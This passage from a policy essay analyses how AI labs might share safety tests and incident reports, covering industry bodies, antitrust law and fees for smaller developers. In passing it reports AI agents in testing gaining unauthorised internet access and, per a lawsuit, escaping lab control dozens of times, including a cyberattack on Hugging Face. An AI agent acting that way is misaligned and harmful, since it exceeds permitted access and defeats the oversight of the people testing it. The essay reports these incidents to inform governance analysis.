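Kara and the Forum disagree most clearly about near misses. The Hugging Face case supports Kara, since the early warnings were near misses and voluntary arrangements led to no visible action on them. But a legal duty might not have helped much either. OpenAI's on-call staff decided the June alert wasn't serious enough to stop the test, and they might also have decided it wasn't serious enough to report. A rule that names a specific event, such as any unauthorised access to the internet by a model in testing, would leave less to their judgement and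 produce fewer unimportant reports than a duty to report every anomaly.

On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations that includes Nvidia, published a rival industry proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would turn them into tests and guidance that others could reuse. No single company could control its findings. SAFE would reach many more companies than the Forum does, but the proposal was still a draft, and confidential reporting doesn't by itself give a lab a reason to report.

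At an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing information about AI incidents. Countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that Wong cited aviation as a model and wanted to include near misses. The pilot would also respect security concerns and commercially sensitive information, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *前沿AI具风险 黄循财总理建议各国开展事故通报试点计划*.

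Wong's most useful point was that governments and businesses also see failures, because they use the models. Their reports would do some harm to the labs' reputations, but the labs wouldn't have to write them, so the pilot could collect information even about a lab that would rather free ride. But users can't see a lab's internal tests, where the 2026 attacks began. The United States and China, where most of the leading labs are based, also had not joined the September declaration that led to the meeting, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes.

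The legal risk of disclosure became more concrete on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the attorney general's office describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents that many times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

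The case doesn't show that OpenAI would have been safer keeping quiet, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and the state also complains that OpenAI gave too little information in response to its subpoenas. But a lab with an incident that nobody else has noticed might still decide that silence is safer. Safe harbour could change that decision only if it bound everyone who might sue. Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents, so a promise of leniency from California alone would offer limited protection.

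## Joint bodies, membership and competition law

Safe harbour would protect a lab that reports its own failures, but it wouldn't settle whether rival labs may pool their safety work or which labs a pool may turn away. These questions matter more when one organisation offers tests, warnings and approved auditors together, because a lab that is shut out loses all three. By late 2026 one organisation was offering several services to its members, and three labs were planning another.

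### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund it. The founders announced that members must develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to the models' safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. A start-up that adapts another company's model probably wouldn't qualify, even if it offered to pay.

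Members can use the information-sharing agreement, take part in workshops and help decide what the Forum works on. The Forum publishes many of its reports, so the main benefits it can withhold from non-members are confidential warnings and contact with other labs' safety staff.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers. The fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. In 2025 it announced 11 grants totaling just over $5 million for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

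Contributions to this pool are donations, because labs that gave nothing can still use much of the research. The pool is also small. Anthropic's planned investment in its partnership with Accenture would reach $10 million in under three weeks.

### The planned Standards Authority

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted substantial funding, mostly from industry, for skilled staff and computing power.

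The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is expected to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors.

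One news aggregator reported that the authority formally launched around the start of October. That would have been well ahead of the reported schedule, and no known statement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic supports the claim. In early December it was still safest to treat the authority as a plan.

The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private body that supervises American brokers. The comparison leaves out what gives FINRA its power: the law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. These firms therefore can't free ride by staying out. The labs originally wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

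Without compulsion, most of the reported functions would be hard to fund through access fees. Any lab can follow a published testing standard without paying for it. It can also hire a certified auditor, although the authority could charge auditors for certification and they could pass the cost on to their clients. A certificate that a lab meets the standard is the easiest thing to withhold, but it is valuable only if customers, insurers or governments ask for it.

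The companies haven't said publicly who could join, how votes would work, what members would pay or what would happen to a member that broke the rules. They also haven't explained how the authority would divide its work with the Forum, to which all three belong.

### The White House Accord

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, each of the six signatory companies is supposed to check itself by setting up internal controls, bringing in an external auditor and having a board committee review the results. The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

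Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
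- Also by 31 January, each will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These steps don't require the companies to share a test, an auditor or an incident report, but they give six companies a reason to look for auditors in the same few weeks, when experienced testers are already scarce. The companies may also choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify any.

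| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Shared resources | Warnings, workshops, research grants | Testing and reporting standards, certified auditors | None required |
| Who pays | Members, with donors to the AI Safety Fund | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's proposal | Each company pays for its own controls and auditor |
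| Way of dealing with a company that stays out | Withhold confidential warnings | Not announced | None |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the Accord but warned that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The power to exclude companies wouldn't solve that problem, because exclusion doesn't deter a company that already wants to leave.

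### Would a package help?

Either the Forum or the Standards Authority could offer tests and incident data together. Fang and Norman's condition implies that bundling them helps when enough labs badly want one resource and not the other. There are no published figures for what any lab would pay for either, so applying the condition to real labs relies on reasoning rather than evidence.

Suppose an organiser wants to sell a restricted test suite and an incident service to six labs. Each resource costs $16 million, however many labs use it. Three labs value the tests at $5 million and three at $2 million, and the same is true of the incident service. Sold separately, each resource can raise at most $15 million, so the organiser can't afford either. Whether selling them as a package would cover both costs depends on whether the same labs value both highly. The table gives amounts in millions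 of dollars.

| Labs that value neither, one or both at 5 | Most that separate sale can raise | Revenue from the pair at 7 | Can the labs cover the cost of 32? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 1 | 30 | 35 | Yes, with the pair |
| 2, 2, 2 | 30 | 28 | No |
| 3, 0, 3 | 30 | 21 | No |

Reasonable arguments support both the top and bottom rows. A lab with strong in-house tests may gain little from another test suite but want to know how its rivals' models have failed. A lab whose models are widely used already sees many failures in its own products, and may have more use for tests of abilities that customers seldom reveal. The two labs' needs would then differ, and offering both resources as a package could work.

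But a developer's size may matter more. If labs with many releases want both resources and developers with one small model want neither, offering the two as a package will add little.

I am guessing without data, but the Forum's members, which are all large, may differ mainly in what they specialise in, and size could become the main difference once smaller developers join. If so, the organiser could offer the large labs a package and let everyone else buy the parts separately.

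The most direct way to find out would be to offer the tests, the incident service and a bundle of both at several prices and record who buys what. An independent economist could instead collect confidential bids, though labs would have a reason to bid low if their bids affected their fees. Records of how often each lab uses each resource would be cheaper to collect, but a lab may run a free test many times and still refuse to pay for it.

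With six labs, one lab's answer can change which method raises more. In the middle row, selling the resources separately raises slightly more than selling them as a pair. If one of the two labs that want both resources turned out to want only one, the pair would raise 28 and separate sale at most 27. An organiser would need data on several resources over several years before relying on such a small difference. Fang and Norman's condition is for large groups, so even with good data it would be only a rough guide here.

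A package might also encourage members to report incidents, whether or not this condition holds. In the earlier example, a club of three labs fails because each member would spend $3 million on its own report to read reports worth $2 million to it. If members that report also get a test suite worth $2 million more to them than its fee, each gains $1 million by taking part. The club still needs some way to discover unreported incidents.

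### What American law allows

Labs that buy safety resources together are competitors making an agreement, so competition law applies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, whatever their benefits. They judge most other cooperation under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

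According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, labs that agree to slow model development could face the automatic ban, because a court may see this as restricting output. Labs that jointly invest in safety research, while each sets its own development schedule, are in a much better legal position. Most shared tests and incident databases fall into this second category.

A safety motive doesn't always excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional association's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The association had argued that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. Joint safety research can also let rivals agree to slow that research down. In the 1960s the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the controls, and the companies settled the case in 1969.

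The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the authorities are also liable only for the actual harm, not the triple damages that a successful private plaintiff normally gets. The Act also protects organisations that write voluntary standards, but only if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A Standards Authority that three labs controlled might therefore struggle to qualify. Even if it did, this protection wouldn't extend to the companies taking part.

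There is little current official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The government withdrew its 2000 guidelines in December 2024, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* recounts. Those guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of the affected market, but a group containing most of the leading labs would probably have been too big to qualify.

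Since then the authorities have judged each collaboration on its facts, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026). The authorities asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) shows that they were still working on the guidance in July.

Selling resources only as a package may also count as a *tie*, which makes customers take one product in order to get another. American courts can find a tie illegal when the seller has enough power in the market for the product customers want that it can force them to take the other one. If labs could get the industry's incident reports only by buying the club's own biology tests, an independent company selling rival tests would have reason to complain.

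Mixed bundling is safer because labs can buy either resource alone, but a large enough discount on the package could still draw a complaint. In the six-lab example, an organiser might charge 5 for each resource and 7 for both. A lab that had already bought the incident service could then add the club's tests for 2, a price an independent seller might be unable to match.

Turning away a competitor is legal in some cases. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, once let its members make it harder for their local rivals to join, and in 1945 the Supreme Court upheld an order against those rules. In 1985 the Court held that a buying group for office-supply shops hadn't automatically broken the law by expelling a member. For an expulsion to be automatically illegal, the group generally had to have market power or control something that rivals needed to compete.

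A club of AI labs would be closer to the newspaper case if labs came to need its reports or certificates to do business. This is a problem for the theory of excludable goods, because the more labs need a resource, the more effective the threat of exclusion is and the more carefully a court may examine it. Admitting any lab that meets published security rules and pays a reasonable fee is easier to defend than letting members vote on whether to admit their competitors.

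Courts also look at how standards bodies reach decisions. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to block approval of plastic pipe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they were not immune from an antitrust claim. Three labs with closed models could face similar suspicion if they wrote a standard that open models couldn't meet.

### What European law allows

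The European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, unless they produce benefits that customers share, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the main guidance, a standard is generally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A body that fails one of these conditions can still be legal, but it has to show that its effects on competition are acceptable.

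A separate regulation exempts many joint research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. Among other conditions, the partners normally have to be able to use the final results. Depending on how the Commission defined the market, a large group of leading labs might exceed that share and would then need to justify the project on its facts.

European law also limits what labs can tell each other. Technical details of a failure are much less sensitive than prices, release dates or plans for computing power. Even one exchange of sensitive plans can break the law. When labs share red-teamers, a lab's booking often reveals when it intends to release a model. An independent manager could keep the calendar and tell each lab only its own dates.

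Tying and refusal to supply are mainly a problem under the EU's rules for dominant companies. A dominant seller may break the law by forcing customers to take a second product, or by withholding something indispensable without a good reason. Security could be a good reason to refuse a lab access to dangerous test questions, provided the organiser held its founders to the same security rules.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for using technical cooperation with Daimler to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. To avoid a similar restriction on competition, a shared safety test should set a minimum and leave each lab free to do more.

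### Do labs need a waiver?

Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain discussions of safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Even a small legal risk can deter sharing because damages are so large. Suppose sharing is worth $5 million to a lab, and the lab sees a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit over $100 million of harm. With triple damages, the expected cost is $6 million, so the lab won't share. If the research act limits the award to actual damages, the expected cost falls to $2 million and sharing is worthwhile.

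Felstead suggests that fear of competition law limited the 2025 cross-tests to released models. That is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI and Anthropic could also have wanted to keep unreleased models secret.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he didn't think the three companies needed an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. The Indian Express also reports that antitrust experts pointed to existing legal doctrines and to an earlier official statement permitting companies to share cybersecurity information. The labs have already cooperated without a waiver, which supports this view. Forum members have shared warnings under their agreement since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

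The two sides are partly discussing different proposals. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes far beyond pooling tests. A slowdown agreement probably needs legislation or government direction, but a well-run incident database probably doesn't. Treating the two as one request makes sharing look more legally dangerous than it is and a broad waiver look more necessary.

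Labs can reduce the remaining doubt more cheaply by describing a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and asking whether it intends to object. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to object to a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity. Such an answer doesn't stop private lawsuits, but it gives a lab's lawyers more to rely on than a withdrawn guideline does.

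Congress could also pass a narrow exemption. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff in July 2026 that would cover labs sharing threat information. Such an exemption could help labs respond to attacks on models. It might not cover joint purchases of tests, though these carry little legal risk if the labs take basic precautions.

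Officials hadn't ruled out safety cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The strongest opposition was to the antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he warned this could be "moat digging", in which leading companies protect themselves from competitors.

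### The charge that joint bodies shut others out

Smaller companies share Ferguson's worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them under an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

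The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would strangle new companies, and that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to labs like Anthropic and OpenAI. A standard can exclude such models without mentioning them. For example, if a rule requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a lab that runs the model on its own computers can easily comply, but a developer whose users have already downloaded copies may find it impossible.

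These critics are right that the labs have a motive, though that doesn't prove it drives their proposals. In the theory, members have one good reason to welcome newcomers: sharing the fixed costs. But the saving can be small. If six labs split a cost of $12 million, each pays $2 million. A seventh member lowers each share to about $1.71 million, saving each existing member about $290,000. If better tests help the newcomer take more profit than that from each of them, they would rather keep it out.

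Safety is a reason to give competitors access rather than exclude them. Members may benefit when a competitor becomes safer, and the public almost certainly does. A body that controls access should therefore explain refusals and let an outsider hear appeals, particularly when the applicant competes with the body's founders.

### Letting smaller developers in

Suppose five large labs each value a package of tests and incident data at $10 million, and fifteen small developers each value it at $1 million. The package costs $30 million to maintain. Restricting access adds $0.2 million per user for security checks. A single fee for all twenty would have to be $1.7 million, so the small developers would refuse to pay it. The table compares the alternatives in millions of dollars. The levy assumes yearly revenue of $1 billion for each large lab and $10 million for each small developer.

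| Arrangement | Each large lab pays | Each small developer pays | Total benefit minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fee, with small developers shut out | 6.2 | No access | 19 |
| Tiered fees | 5.3 | 0.5 | 31 |
| Outside subsidy of 3 for small developers | 6.2 | 0 | 31 |
| Compulsory levy of 0.66% of revenue | 6.6 | 0.07 | 31 |
| Open access, if the large labs still pay | 6 | 0 | 35 |

Open access looks best in the table because it needs no security checks. It doesn't suit secret test questions, but it does suit testing standards, software and the general lessons from incidents, which open-model developers could then use on equal terms. But the large labs may free ride, and if none of them pays, the net benefit is zero.

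Tiered fees can help both small developers and large labs. The small developers pay more than it costs to admit them, so each large lab's bill falls from 6.2 to 5.3. FS-ISAC already charges bigger financial firms more. The organiser should base the tiers on something it can check, such as revenue or the computing power used for training, so that a large lab can't claim to be small. But even a low fee may exclude volunteers who maintain an open model and earn nothing from it.

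A subsidy can pay for those volunteers at less than a tenth of the total cost in this example, because the large labs still cover the $30 million. A government or foundation could pay for access directly, which would also make it harder for the founders to use price as an excuse for exclusion. The CVE funding scare showed the risk of depending on one donor, so the subsidy should come from several sources or last for several years.

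A levy deals with free riding most directly, because no lab can escape it by staying out. It also lets the organiser give everyone access. Each large lab pays more than under tiered fees, but much less than the $10 million that the package is worth to it. The main danger is that labs would have to keep paying even if the fund's tests were poor. Regular outside reviews and a choice of approved test providers would reduce that danger.

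Only a government can impose a levy on labs that refuse to join. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei argued that only law could make every company comply with safety rules, and proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since his first essay. It also quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that big labs can absorb fixed compliance costs that developers of small custom models can't.

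This is a serious objection to compulsory testing, and cheap access doesn't resolve it. If an audit costs a small developer $2 million in staff time and fees, free access to a package worth $1 million still leaves it $1 million worse off. Exempting all small developers would avoid that cost, but some downloadable models from tiny companies could be dangerous. A better rule would base audit duties on what a model can do, using a cheap initial test to identify which models need further testing. The levy could pay for that test and for the audits of developers that can't afford them.
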